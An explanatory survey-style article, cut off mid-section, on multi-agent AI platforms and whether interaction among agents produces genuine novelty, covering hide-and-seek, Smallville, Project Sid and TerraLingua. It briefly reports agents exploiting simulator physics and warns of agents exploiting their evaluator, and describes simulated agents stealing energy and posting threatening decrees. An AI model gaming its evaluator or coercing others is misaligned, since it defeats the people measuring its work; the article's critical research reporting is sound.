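# Multi-agent platforms where AI agents coordinate, improve and produce new work

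## What a shared environment for AI agents is and how it could produce novelty

A multi-agent platform is software that puts many AI agents in a shared, persistent environment and lets them act on it and on each other. The environment may be a simulated town, an internet forum, a code repository or an archive of research papers. In early versions, the agents were small neural networks that learned everything inside the simulation. In most newer ones, they are language models that can already write, program and argue when they start. Some builders want to model human society, others want to produce software or mathematics, and a few mainly want to see whether a population of agents will keep producing new things when nobody assigns the next task. Many builders hope that interaction itself will lead the group to results that no single agent would have reached and no human built in.

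### One note and two agents

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines an agent as something that performs actions, observes their effects and uses the feedback to adapt what it does next. It divides a language-model agent into the model and the code around it, which it calls the harness and many engineers call the scaffold. The model only turns text into text. The scaffold builds the prompts, runs the tools, keeps track of the state of the task and repeats the cycle without a human in between.

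Suppose a company keeps a shared folder with a text file of notes and a program that imports customer records. The text file contains one line: "Import crashes at row 4112. Cause unknown."

1. The scaffold starts an agent. It loads the task, a list of permitted commands and the note into the model's context window, the amount of text a model can work with at once.
2. The model outputs a command to print row 4112. The scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the context window. The customer's date of birth turns out to be 31 February.
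3. The model outputs a second command, which replaces the note with "Row 4112 has an impossible date. Check dates before import." The scaffold saves the file and ends the run, and the contents of the context window are gone.
4. The next day the scaffold starts another agent on the same model, with no record of the earlier run. This agent reads the new note, adds a date check to the program, and the import goes through.

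The folder is a shared environment, a lasting place that several agents can read and change. The note and the date check are artifacts, things an agent leaves there that others can use later. The two agents never exchanged a message. Biologists call coordination through traces in the environment stigmergy, and the usual example is an ant following a scent trail that other ants laid. Traces can also mislead, and if the first agent had written down the wrong cause, the second would probably have started from that mistake.

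### Where a change can last

The model in the example was the same on both days, as is normal, because a model's weights (the numbers learned in training) usually stay fixed during a run. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems whose parts adapt to one another, represents an agent as a pair $a = (m, h)$ of model and harness. The agent changes only if $m$ or $h$ changes and the change persists across runs. By that standard, many agents can talk for a long time without any of them changing.

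So a change lasts only if it is stored somewhere. It can be stored in private notes that the scaffold feeds back to the same agent later, in the scaffold's code if agents are allowed to edit it, in the weights if someone retrains the model on records of the run, or in shared artifacts in the environment, which help any agent that opens them. *TerraLingua* (2026), which describes a simulated world whose agents leave texts to their successors, concludes that with frozen weights any growth in complexity must come from the shared environment. That is slightly too strong, because growth could also come from private notes or editable scaffolds, but it explains why so many platforms are built around a common archive.

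It also offers a quick way to check claims of self-improvement, meaning a lasting gain in agents' performance that their own activity caused. If nobody can identify which file, code or weights changed, there is no reason to expect the gain to last beyond the run.

### Three routes to complexity

Storage by itself produces nothing new. Researchers have proposed roughly three ways in which interaction could: rivalry, accumulation and selection.

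*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the case for rivalry with a thought experiment. One player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid and tries to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and once the player finds it, there is nothing left to learn. If an opponent places a white stone after each black one, the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia. The extra difficulty comes entirely from the opponent and rises as the opponent improves. Leibo and colleagues call such a self-generated sequence of challenges an autocurriculum. The best-known demonstration came later, from agents playing hide-and-seek.

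Autocurricula can stall. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, each strategy beats one rival and loses to another, so the players keep cycling through the same challenges. Forgetting has a similar effect, because an old strategy can return once a player no longer remembers how to beat it. When there are few possible strategies, play tends to settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Successful training methods therefore pit the learner against a large and varied set of past opponents, in games with an enormous number of possible strategies. Language-model agents with fixed weights also need a place to record what they learned from their last defeat.

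Agents can accumulate work without competing against an opponent. They keep, copy and modify artifacts, and later agents start from where earlier ones stopped. *TerraLingua* takes three requirements for this from research on human culture: faithful transmission, retention of helpful changes, and repeated refinement. Population size also matters. Leibo and colleagues cite evidence that larger human societies are less likely to lose a craft because one master artisan happens to die.

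Having many agents is not enough, though. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) examined Moltbook, a very large forum for AI agents, and found that agents interacted often but carried little forward from one another. Individual agents' writing changed only modestly, feedback from others did not steer it, and no shared points of reference lasted.

On the third route, something determines what survives, such as a verifier (a program that checks or scores a proposed solution without relying on its author's claims) or scarcity, as when agents must find energy to stay alive. Work on artificial evolution adds another requirement, which Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) report in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. Individuals must meet a minimal criterion to reproduce, and evolution must keep creating new ways of meeting it. Otherwise, the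 search ends once every individual meets the criterion. Their example is POET, a system that evolves obstacle terrains together with the agents that cross them. They expect POET to level off once the agents can handle every terrain it can generate.

The selector also has to be hard to fool. Zong and colleagues warn of agents that exploit the evaluator or adapt too closely to one partner, and of populations that lose diversity, which leaves no differences to select between. They also combined progress curves from earlier papers and found that progress slowed towards a plateau as runs went on. They left out runs that showed no improvement, so the average, if anything, overstates the gains.

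### A definition of open-endedness

A plateau raises the question of what it would mean for a system not to have one. Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness from the standpoint of an observer who watches a system produce artifacts $X_1, X_2, \ldots$ and tries to predict the later ones. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting artifact $T$ after seeing the first $t$. The system is novel if, however much the observer has seen, there is always a harder artifact still to come:

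$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

It is learnable if seeing more of the history always makes a given artifact easier to predict:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

An open-ended system meets both conditions. The numbers in the rows below are invented to illustrate the difference. In the first row, each note builds one step on the previous one, and the observer's expected error is the number of steps from the last note it read to the note it is predicting.

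| Invented system | Expected error | Note 5, after reading 2 | Note 6, after reading 2 | Note 5, after reading 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes that build on each other | $T-t$ | 3 | 4 | 1 | Passes |
| Posts that vary one template | $1/t$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Fails: learnable, not novel |
| Unrelated texts, each stranger than the last | $T$ | 5 | 6 | 5 | Fails: novel, not learnable |

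Hughes and colleagues illustrate the two failures with a television. A screen of random static is learnable, but nothing on it is new once the observer has learned the distribution of the dots. If someone keeps switching the set to arbitrary channels, each switch may surprise the observer, but the earlier channels don't help predict the next one.

Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer and the time horizon. A series of aircraft designs may be open-ended for an engineering student, but not for a mouse that can't understand them or an alien that knows so much about flight that it finds nothing new in them. A finite run can't establish a claim about all future artifacts, so in practice the claim holds up to some horizon. For AdA, an agent trained on a huge space of simulated tasks, novelty began to level off after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues also offer a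 looser form of learnability, in which the error may occasionally rise as long as the probability of a rise stays below a small number $\delta$. An open-ended system isn't necessarily useful, since it could keep working on obscure theorems, and Hughes and colleagues name this as a problem for whoever has to steer it.

By this definition, a language model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended, because an observer able to model the dataset would eventually stop being surprised by the model's output. But Hughes and colleagues argue that the output also depends on the model's context, so a changing context, combined with some external measure of validity, could in principle keep producing new combinations. A shared archive can supply the changing context, and a verifier can supply the external measure. This is probably the best theoretical argument for building these platforms, though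 it shows only that they could work.

### Why "emergent" is a weak claim

Reports from multi-agent platforms often describe a behaviour as emergent, meaning that the group did something no prompt or rule specified. That claim is weakly supported until researchers have ruled out the prompt, the training data and human intervention as sources of the behaviour.

Prompts can distort the results of a simulation. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) audits 576 studies that use language models to simulate human society and finds that 91.1% break at least one of six rules of sound design. In one study of how fake news spreads, the prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits existing beliefs. Removing that instruction reduced the share of agents who believed the fake news from 56% to 33%. But when the auditors redesigned a study of friendship networks so that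 agents had to get to know each other by talking, a few agents still ended up with far more friends than the rest. The audit covers only simulations of human society, so its percentages do not apply to platforms where agents write code or prove theorems.

Training data is harder to rule out, as a dispute over the naming game shows. In this game, randomly paired agents each pick a name from a list, gaining points if they match and losing points if they don't. Populations of language models settle on one shared name without central direction. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) gave 14 models the rules, and most recognised a coordination game and knew the best move after a match. Fewer predicted that play would converge. The agents might therefore be reproducing textbook results. Barrie and Törnberg also pointed to a rule in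 the simulation code that cuts an agent's list to the last matched name, which favours agreement from the start.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the experimenters, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, reported that all the models they questioned interpreted the game as having a single partner. Keeping the first successful name makes sense with one partner, but in a population it would leave different pairs using different names. They also reported that agents with no preference when tested alone formed populations that favoured certain names, and that small committed minorities could overturn a settled convention. These last two findings are much better evidence than the convergence itself. Training on text about coordination games may well lead a model to predict agreement, but it does not explain a bias that appears only in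 the group.

The problem is likely to grow as models improve. In the audit in *The PIMMUR Principles*, current frontier models identified the experiment's purpose in 65.2% of cases, compared with 50.8% for older models in a smaller pilot.

Human owners may also shape what agents post. Agents on Moltbook wake on a regular schedule, so Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, treated evenly spaced posts as a sign that an agent was acting autonomously and irregular gaps as a sign that its owner had intervened. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced. None of the six viral episodes Li examined clearly began with an autonomous agent. Timing is indirect evidence, since an unreliable server also produces irregular gaps, but it was enough to weaken the most excited claims about the site.

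### Questions to put to every case

A group of ten agents should be compared with a single agent that has the same model and the same total budget, because one agent making ten attempts might do as well. An ablation, which removes one component such as the shared archive, can then show what that component contributed. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) makes a baseline from the run's own records by shifting the agents' histories in time relative to one another. This preserves each agent's own pattern but breaks its alignment with the others, so any coordination that looks just as strong after the shift did not come from the interaction.

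In the naming game, populations of the same model do not always settle on the same name. Someone who observed only one run would see a convention form but couldn't tell whether a second run would produce the same one.

A verifier is the most reliable way to judge output, where one exists. For essays, customs and institutions, the judge is often another language model, and such judges vary a good deal. When *The PIMMUR Principles* compared six models with human coders on whether a prompt steered its agents, agreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

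Humans write the prompts and choose the tasks. They may also restart stuck agents, correct them partway through or pick the most striking transcript to publish, and published accounts do not always mention this.

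## Early systems, from hide-and-seek to Project Sid

The oldest system covered here dates from 2019, when researchers at the AI company OpenAI had small neural networks play hide-and-seek against each other. These agents had no prompts and had never processed human text, so neither can explain what they did. Language-model agents followed in 2023 with Smallville, a simulated town of 25 residents, and in 2024 Project Sid put hundreds of them into the video game Minecraft. The later agents behaved much more like humans, but the origin of their behaviour is much harder to establish because it could have come from their prompts or training data.

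### Hide-and-seek (2019)

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes a simulated arena with one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Agents could move, grab an object or lock it in place. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

A game lasted 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and nobody scored. After that, the hiders received +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. An agent that strayed too far from the play area received −10. No reward depended on touching a box or a ramp.

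The agents learned by self-play, with the same network controlling both teams. A reinforcement-learning algorithm repeatedly adjusted the network so that it became more likely to choose actions that had led to more reward. Because both sides improved together, each always faced an opponent of roughly its own strength, which produces an autocurriculum. The game counts below come from Baker and colleagues, except the last, which comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

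| Games played, roughly | Side | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Both | Seekers chase, hiders run |
| 25 million | Hiders | Build a fort from boxes and walls, and lock it |
| 100 million | Seekers | Push a ramp against the fort and jump in |
| 110 million | Hiders | Drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
| 380 million | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort |
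| 458 million | Hiders | Lock the boxes as well before building the fort |

The researchers had expected the fourth strategy to be the last. Riding a box, which they called box surfing, worked because the simulator let agents move by applying a force to themselves even when they weren't touching the ground. An agent on top of a box could therefore grip it and take it along. Packt Hub reports that some hiders also abused the contact physics to remove ramps from the arena, and some seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Nobody designed these moves, and most would fail with real boxes.

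The escalation stopped because the arena offered no more useful strategies. Once the hiders had locked every box and ramp, the seekers had no tools left, and Baker and colleagues accept that the number of possible strategies is limited, probably to these six. Even so, the hiders' reward kept falling after they learned the last defence, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock everything.

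The arena's contents seem to have mattered more than the number of players. One hider against one seeker still went through all six stages in arenas with random walls. Without walls, teams of one to three reached only four stages, and single players reached two. However, teams of two and three hiders locked 25% and 36% more boxes, respectively, than a lone hider during the preparation phase.

The researchers tested what agents would learn without a rival by rewarding some for reaching situations they had rarely been in before. These agents moved objects around with no obvious purpose, and moved them less when the reward was based on more details of the arena. This is fairly good evidence that having an opponent contributed to what the other agents learned, although the two groups also had different rewards.

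The skills did not carry over well to other tasks. Baker and colleagues gave the trained network five new tasks and let it keep learning. It beat an untrained network on three of them, by modest margins. But it learned to build a shelter around a cylinder slightly more slowly than the untrained network, despite having built forts over hundreds of millions of games. Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, asked in Quanta Magazine whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche or to help them handle situations they have never met. These results look closer to fitting agents to one niche.

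### Smallville (2023)

Agents built on language models don't need hundreds of millions of practice games, because the models have already learned a wide range of human behaviour from their training text. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park, Morris and colleagues used one of the models behind ChatGPT to run 25 agents in a cartoon town with houses, shops, a college and a cafe. They wanted to create believable characters for uses such as games and rehearsing difficult conversations. Each agent began with a paragraph about its job, habits and acquaintances, which the software split into separate memories.

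Two days of town life produce far more text than the model's context window could hold. The scaffold therefore kept a memory stream for each agent, a list of everything it had observed, with the time of each entry and the time the agent last used it. Before each decision, the scaffold scored every memory on three measures:

- **Recency** starts at 1 and falls by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the agent last retrieved the memory.
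- **Importance** is a rating from 1 (brushing teeth) to 10 (a break-up), which the language model gives when the memory is created.
- **Relevance** measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The software turns both texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and computes the cosine of the angle between them.

It then rescaled each measure so that the lowest value among the memories became 0 and the highest became 1, and added the three:

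$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{importance} + \text{relevance}$$

Suppose an agent called Maria is thinking about Valentine's Day and has only three memories. The hours, importance ratings and cosine similarities here are invented, and the arrows point from raw to rescaled values.

| Memory | Hours since use | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabella invited Maria to a Valentine's party | 20 | 0.905 → 0.57 | 6 → 0.71 | 0.80 → 1.00 | 2.28 |
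| Maria has a crush on Klaus | 48 | 0.786 → 0.00 | 8 → 1.00 | 0.55 → 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Maria is drinking coffee | 1 | 0.995 → 1.00 | 1 → 0.00 | 0.30 → 0.00 | 1.00 |

For the invitation, raw recency is $0.995^{20} \approx 0.905$, which rescales to $(0.905-0.786)/(0.995-0.786) \approx 0.57$. If the prompt has room for two memories, it includes the invitation and the crush but not the coffee. Without the rescaling, importance would outweigh the other two measures, and the crush would come first.

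Agents that only retrieved memories gave shallow answers. When a researcher asked an agent called Klaus whom he would like to spend an hour with, he chose a dorm neighbour he met only in passing. Park and colleagues therefore added reflection. Whenever the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the model received the latest 100 memories and generated three questions about them. The scaffold retrieved memories relevant to each question, and the model drew conclusions from them, for example that Klaus is dedicated to his research. The scaffold then added these conclusions to the memory stream, so later reflections could build on them. With reflection, Klaus instead chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

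Planning kept agents from repeating themselves. When the scaffold prompted the model only for what Klaus should do now, he ate lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00, since lunch was a plausible answer each time. So the model first outlined the day in five to eight parts, then broke these into hours and finally into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. The agent could revise the plan when it noticed something that called for a reaction.

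For the main test, the researchers gave Isabella, who works at the cafe, the intention to hold a Valentine's party there at a set time. They also gave Maria her crush on Klaus and made another agent, Sam, a candidate for mayor. Over two game days without further intervention, the number of agents who knew about Sam's candidacy rose from one to eight, and the number who knew about the party rose from one to thirteen. The researchers checked each agent's claim to know against the conversation in which it had heard the news. The share of agent pairs who knew of each other rose from 0.167 to 0.74.

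Isabella invited guests to the party and decorated the cafe with Maria's help, and Maria asked Klaus to come. Twelve agents heard about the party from others, and five of them came. Of the other seven, three cited other commitments, and four told a researcher they were interested but had made no plan to go.

In the ablation, a hundred people ranked interview answers by how believable they were, and the researchers turned the rankings into ratings like those used in chess.

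| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full architecture | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers writing in character | 22.95 |
| No access to the memory stream | 21.21 |

Each component made the agents' answers more believable. But every version drew on memories from the same full run, and nobody re-ran the town without reflection or planning, so the ablation can't show whether the party would have happened without them. The evidence for the party also comes from a single run, which took several days and cost thousands of dollars.

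### Project Sid (2024)

Altera's *Project Sid* (2024) moved from a town to what the company called a civilisation. Its agents lived in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make things from them, and had to act in real time. This can lead an agent to contradict itself if its separate parts call the language model independently. When Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe, her chat module may answer "Sure thing!" while her action module sends her off exploring, and Bob then tries to mine with a pickaxe he doesn't have.

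Altera designed an agent architecture called PIANO, short for Parallel Information Aggregation via Neural Orchestration. Its ten modules, including memory, goal generation, social awareness and speech, run at the same time, each at its own speed, and all read from and write to a shared record of the agent's state. One module, the cognitive controller, uses a filtered version of that record to make high-level decisions, then sends them to the other modules so that the agent's speech and actions are consistent. Another module compares the expected result of each action with the actual result. Agents with this module collected more kinds of items than agents without it.

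Even so, progress levelled off after 49 agents, working separately over four hours, had collected about 320 of Minecraft's roughly 1,000 kinds of items between them.

#### Specialised roles

Thirty agents with identical personalities started in one village, and each had the same goal of surviving and building an efficient community. Every 5 to 10 seconds, each agent reconsidered its current subgoal using a prompt that included a summary of what the others were doing. Afterwards, the language model GPT-4o inferred each agent's role from its subgoals.

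Agents became farmers, miners, guards and engineers, and most kept their roles. Their actions largely matched those roles. Farmers gathered seeds, for example, and guards made fences. Without the social awareness module, the agents' roles were more alike and didn't last. The experiment had three runs per condition, each lasting 20 minutes.

The designers shaped these roles more than the word "autonomous" suggests. The prompt told agents to keep their subgoal unless they had accomplished it, which favours stable roles. The agents without social awareness presumably had the same instruction, so it probably isn't the whole explanation. The kinds of role also depended on the goal Altera set. Scouts and strategists appeared only in villages told to become a military society, and curators and collectors only in artistic ones. The agents divided the labour themselves, since nobody told any of them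 which job to take.

#### A vote on taxes

In the tax experiment, a constitution required 25 ordinary agents to deposit 20% of their belongings in a community chest each tax season. Three more agents campaigned for or against taxes, and one ran the election. Halfway through each 20-minute run, the constitution changed to reflect a vote. Altera ran each condition four times with pro-tax campaigners and four times with anti-tax campaigners.

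Before the vote, agents paid about 20% in tax, although no police enforced the law. In one example with anti-tax campaigners, the vote cut the constitutional rate to 5–10%, and payments fell to 9%. With pro-tax campaigners, payments rose. When Altera froze the constitution, payments stayed level under either campaign, so campaigning changed what agents paid only when it could change the law. When Altera removed the agents' social, goal and grounding modules, payments rose under both campaigns.

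Altera wrote the tax law, the voting procedure and the campaigners' opinions. One anti-tax campaigner's prompt said the tax "should be around 5-10%", the same range that ended up in the constitution. The agents did influence one another, since they passed this view on, voted for it and obeyed the result, but the policy they adopted was one Altera had supplied at the start.

#### The spread of a religion

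The largest analysed run had 500 agents spread over six towns and the countryside. Twenty were priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion devoted to a Flying Spaghetti Monster, and Altera prompted them to convert others. It counted an agent as a direct convert once it said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect one once it said "pasta" or "spaghetti". Both counts were still growing after two hours, and the religion reached other towns as priests and converts travelled.

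This is the weakest of the three results. An agent could move up the conversion scale but never down, and one that declined to join the Church of the Flying Spaghetti Monster would still count as a convert if it used the church's name. The experiment had only one run and no control. It shows that a phrase can spread widely through conversation, but not that any agent acquired a belief or changed its habits.

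The designers left other topics open. Agents in one town talked a lot about ecology, while pranks were popular in another. Each town started with only 33 agents, and their personalities were randomly generated, so these differences may just reflect which agents started where.

### Did the towns replay their training data?

Language models train on many stories in which people throw parties, gossip about elections and complain about taxes, so the agents in both towns may have been reenacting those stories. Barrie and Törnberg raised this objection to the naming game and extended it to arguably every simulation in which language models reproduce a known social pattern.

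The builders concede much of this. In Smallville, an agent called Yuriko said that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *The Wealth of Nations*, a claim that can only have come from the model's training. *Project Sid* acknowledges that agents built on human knowledge can't show how democracy or money would emerge from nothing. *Form Without Function* (2026), a study of Moltbook, adds that simulated towns are set up to elicit social behaviour, since their designers give the agents goals, memories and a social context.

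One reply is that a model's training data contains customs but not the particular facts of a simulation. In Smallville, thirteen residents knew about Isabella's party. That number depended on who met whom, and the researchers could trace the conversations. So the news did spread through interaction, even if the model's habit of inviting people to parties came from its training data.

Project Sid compared agents with and without social awareness, and agents under a fixed and a changeable constitution. The agents had all been through the same training, so training alone can't account for the differences between them. These differences show only that the agents responded to each other and to the law, and there may have been nothing new in how they responded.

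The naming game supports a stronger reply because its bias appeared only in groups. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) traced how this bias arises. With two names to choose from, M and Q, agents almost always kept a name that had worked and dropped one that had failed. By the third interaction they had started to favour one name, because the model responded differently when the letters in a history were swapped. After one history of two failures, it chose M with probability 0.85, but after the same history with the letters swapped, it chose Q with probability only 0.45. Small differences like this then became self-reinforcing as the favoured name succeeded more often.

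The quirk belongs to the model and presumably comes from its training, but it matters only once agents have built up histories with each other. Flint Ashery and colleagues also point to groups running on Llama 3.1 that abandoned an established name for the favoured one without a committed minority. Agents that were only reproducing textbook results would have kept the established name. The Smallville and Project Sid papers report no group tendency of this kind, so this reply supports emergence in general more than it supports emergence in those two projects.

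Barrie and Törnberg suggest testing agents on a game that could not have appeared in any model's training data, though they admit that it is hard to invent one of real scientific interest. They also note that economics students are more likely than others to reach the equilibrium in coordination games. People, like agents, can coordinate by acting on theories they have learned. Their coordination is still real, but it is doubtful as independent evidence for the theory.

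Believability is a poor test of a simulation meant to teach us about human society. An agent can seem plausible in an interview while the town as a whole behaves unlike any real one. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) found in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* that many generative simulations were tested only for believability. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that most studies that compared agents with people found less variation among the agents. There was an early sign of this in Smallville, where Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion for her party, even when it didn't suit her, and gradually adopted other agents' interests.

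Later projects kept much of the design but used it for different purposes. *Infected Smallville* (2025) turned the town and its party into an experiment on how the threat of disease affects social behaviour. *Social World Model for Lifelong Social Intelligence* (2026) aims to improve the model itself by training it on such interactions, which would preserve the agents' experience after a run ends. *Emergence World* (2026) gives its agents more than 120 tools, lets them write new ones, and feeds them live news and weather, so they have to deal with unscripted events.

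## TerraLingua, a simulated world where agents leave texts to their successors

Smallville's two days and Project Sid's few hours were too short for one generation of agents to inherit anything from another. Researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin built a world in which agents live for at most 100 steps and can have offspring and leave written notes that outlast them. *TerraLingua* describes 40 runs of this world, and its main claim is that a culture accumulated in the notes.

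### The rules of the world

The world is a grid of 50 by 50 cells whose opposite edges connect, so an agent that walks off one side reappears on the other. Each run starts with 20 agents in random places, each with 50 units of energy. Agents use one unit each step and regain energy by walking onto food. They die when their energy runs out or after 100 steps.

In a sample prompt from one run, each item of food is worth 10 units. An agent that eats nothing dies at step 50, so it needs five items to live for all 100 steps. Reproducing uses another 50 units, so a full life with one child takes about ten items. A population therefore can't support many agents that spend their time on things other than finding food and reproducing.

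A child is a new agent with a slightly altered copy of its parent's personality, which consists of eight numbers in the prompt. Five are the standard personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and the others are honesty, dominance and fertility. At each birth, every number has a 50% chance of changing by a random amount, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3. A parent with a dominance of 0.87 might have a child with 0.6 or 1, the maximum. Anything else the child knows has to come from messages, artifacts or the model's training.

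On each step, the scaffold shows an agent what is in its field of view, any messages from nearby agents, and a short private memory it wrote on the previous step. The agent then chooses one action. It can move, give or steal energy, reproduce, or create, change or destroy an artifact. It can also broadcast a message to agents in view. In the sample run, an agent called being2 had high dominance and low agreeableness. It stole 10 units of energy from its neighbour being12, and being2 had 59 units after the energy used for the step was deducted. It then noted in its memory that another neighbour seemed friendly, and tried to steal 20 more units from being12.

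An artifact is a text of up to 500 tokens (roughly 350 words) that sits in a cell. Its author decides how long it lasts and can make it permanent. When an agent enters the cell, the scaffold adds the text to the agent's prompt, and the agent can then edit, take or destroy it. Agents therefore read artifacts without having to choose to, unlike the agents of AI Village, who kept records that they never reread.

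Each agent counts positions from its own cell, which makes directions hard to pass on. When being12 announced food at (0,2), it meant two cells north of itself. From where being2 stood, being12 was at (4,1), so being2 had to add the two positions to place the food at (4,3). Written directions work better because a reader normally stands in the cell where the author stood. But if an agent carries the note away, the directions lead to the wrong place.

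### Eight conditions and a model as observer

The researchers ran eight versions of the world, each five times with different random seeds. A run ended when the population died out or after 3,000 steps. All agents used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a fairly small open model from 2025. In the main version, CORE, food was scarce and concentrated in a few places, agents saw only one step of their own history, and the prompt ended with a few lines of instructions to choose their own goals.

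| Condition | Difference from CORE | Average steps survived | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE | | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| CREATIVE | Prompt urges agents to create and innovate | 108 | 9.62 |
| NO MOTIVATION | Prompt gives only the rules of the world | 1,590 | 2.33 |
| INERT | Agents can write artifacts but not read them | 2,251 | 3.29 |
| LONG MEMORY | Agents see 20 steps of history | 755 | 2.84 |
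| ABUNDANCE | Plentiful, evenly spread food and 20 steps of history | 419 | 3.70 |

Of the other two versions, NO PERSONALITY removed the traits and ARTIFACT COST charged 10 units of energy for each artifact.

A run can produce thousands of artifacts, too many for the researchers to read closely, so they gave the logs to an "AI Anthropologist", a pair of Claude models. It worked only after a run had ended, so it could not influence the run. The Anthropologist tagged behaviour such as foraging, altruism or deception, then checked its tags against the log. It also scored each artifact's novelty from 0 to 5 against everything written earlier in the run, and the researchers averaged five such scores.

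To trace descent, it used a list of possible ancestors and what an author could see and remember when writing, and gave each possible link a confidence between 0 and 1. Links with a confidence of at least 0.7 form a family tree of texts, and an artifact's lineage depth is the length of its longest chain of ancestors.

### Why some populations died out sooner

The CREATIVE prompt asked agents to balance creative expression with survival, but they largely neglected survival. Their populations lasted only eight steps longer than an agent's maximum lifespan, so the founders cannot have left many descendants. The observer tagged artifact creation 4.22 times per agent, foraging 0.25 times and reproduction 0.018 times. There is good evidence that this neglect made the populations die out early. CORE differed only in the wording of its prompt, and its populations lasted fifteen times as long. In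 the logs, CREATIVE agents wrote when they needed to eat.

Milder encouragement does not seem to have hurt survival. CORE and NO MOTIVATION populations survived for about equally long, but CORE agents each wrote more than twice as much, so over half of their output depended on a few lines of prompt. Those lines invited agents to "explore, survive, cooperate, compete, fight" and told them that artifacts had effects they could discover. Perhaps as a result, one agent created an "Energy Sharing Hub" that read "Activate to transfer 10 energy." The hub could not transfer anything, since artifacts are only text.

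When agents had 20 steps of history instead of one, their populations lasted less than half as long. The researchers attribute this to cognitive load, with longer prompts making decisions less stable. The experiment didn't test this explanation. Every condition used the same model, and a stronger one might use the longer history well.

ABUNDANCE differed from CORE in both food supply and history length, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of food. LONG MEMORY is a better comparison because its agents had the same history length as those in ABUNDANCE. Average survival was 755 steps in LONG MEMORY and 419 in ABUNDANCE. The researchers suggest that agents with plenty to eat defended territory instead of cooperating, and the observer tagged more aggression and dominance in the ABUNDANCE groups. However, no run combined plentiful food with a one-step history, so plentiful food might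 shorten survival only when agents also have long prompts.

INERT populations, whose agents couldn't read the notes, lasted longest of all, which casts doubt on the claim that the notes were useful. If reading them had helped agents find food or cooperate, these populations should have died out sooner. The researchers attribute their longer survival to shorter prompts. The difference from CORE could be luck, but it provides no evidence that reading helped a population survive. But INERT agents behaved less kindly, with the fewest acts of altruism and the most aggression per agent, so the notes may have affected how agents treated one another.

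### What the agents wrote

The researchers illustrate one CORE lineage that grew into a plan for sharing energy. It began with notes in which agents recorded first meetings and offered to collaborate. In other notes, agents turned these offers into lists of joint projects and refined them. The lineage then branched into a formal energy-sharing protocol and a detailed master plan, and later texts added information from separate notes mapping food.

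A similar note from the experiments, written at step 2, lists four project ideas, including a system for sharing resources. Another, from step 24, opens an "energy sharing portal" with instructions to use the "give" action. Every agent could already give energy to a neighbour, so the portal added no new ability. At most, it helped strangers know what to expect from one another, which is also a large part of what human institutions do.

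In a second, more practical lineage, one agent left markers to find its own way around the grid, and other agents later used them to navigate and find food.

#### Commands and manifestos

Late in one run, an agent created a "command beacon" that ordered everyone to go to (0,6) and threatened "decisive action" against anyone who refused. Nine steps later, a second order also named (0,6), though this would be a different cell unless the order was written from the same place. Between steps 2664 and 2707, four texts called for independence and free collaboration, and the last declared mandates outdated. At step 2790, a new order threatened destruction for unauthorised collaboration.

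The exchange lasted 187 steps, longer than any agent could live. Its later authors probably picked up the dispute from artifacts or messages, so this is decent evidence that a topic can last longer than the agents who started it. The evidence that the orders had any effect is much weaker. The researchers write that governance texts disproportionately influenced behaviour, but they don't report how many agents went to the hub or suffered for staying away. The language of decrees and freedom manifestos is also very common in training data, and some agents' prompts described them as controlling.

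#### False warnings

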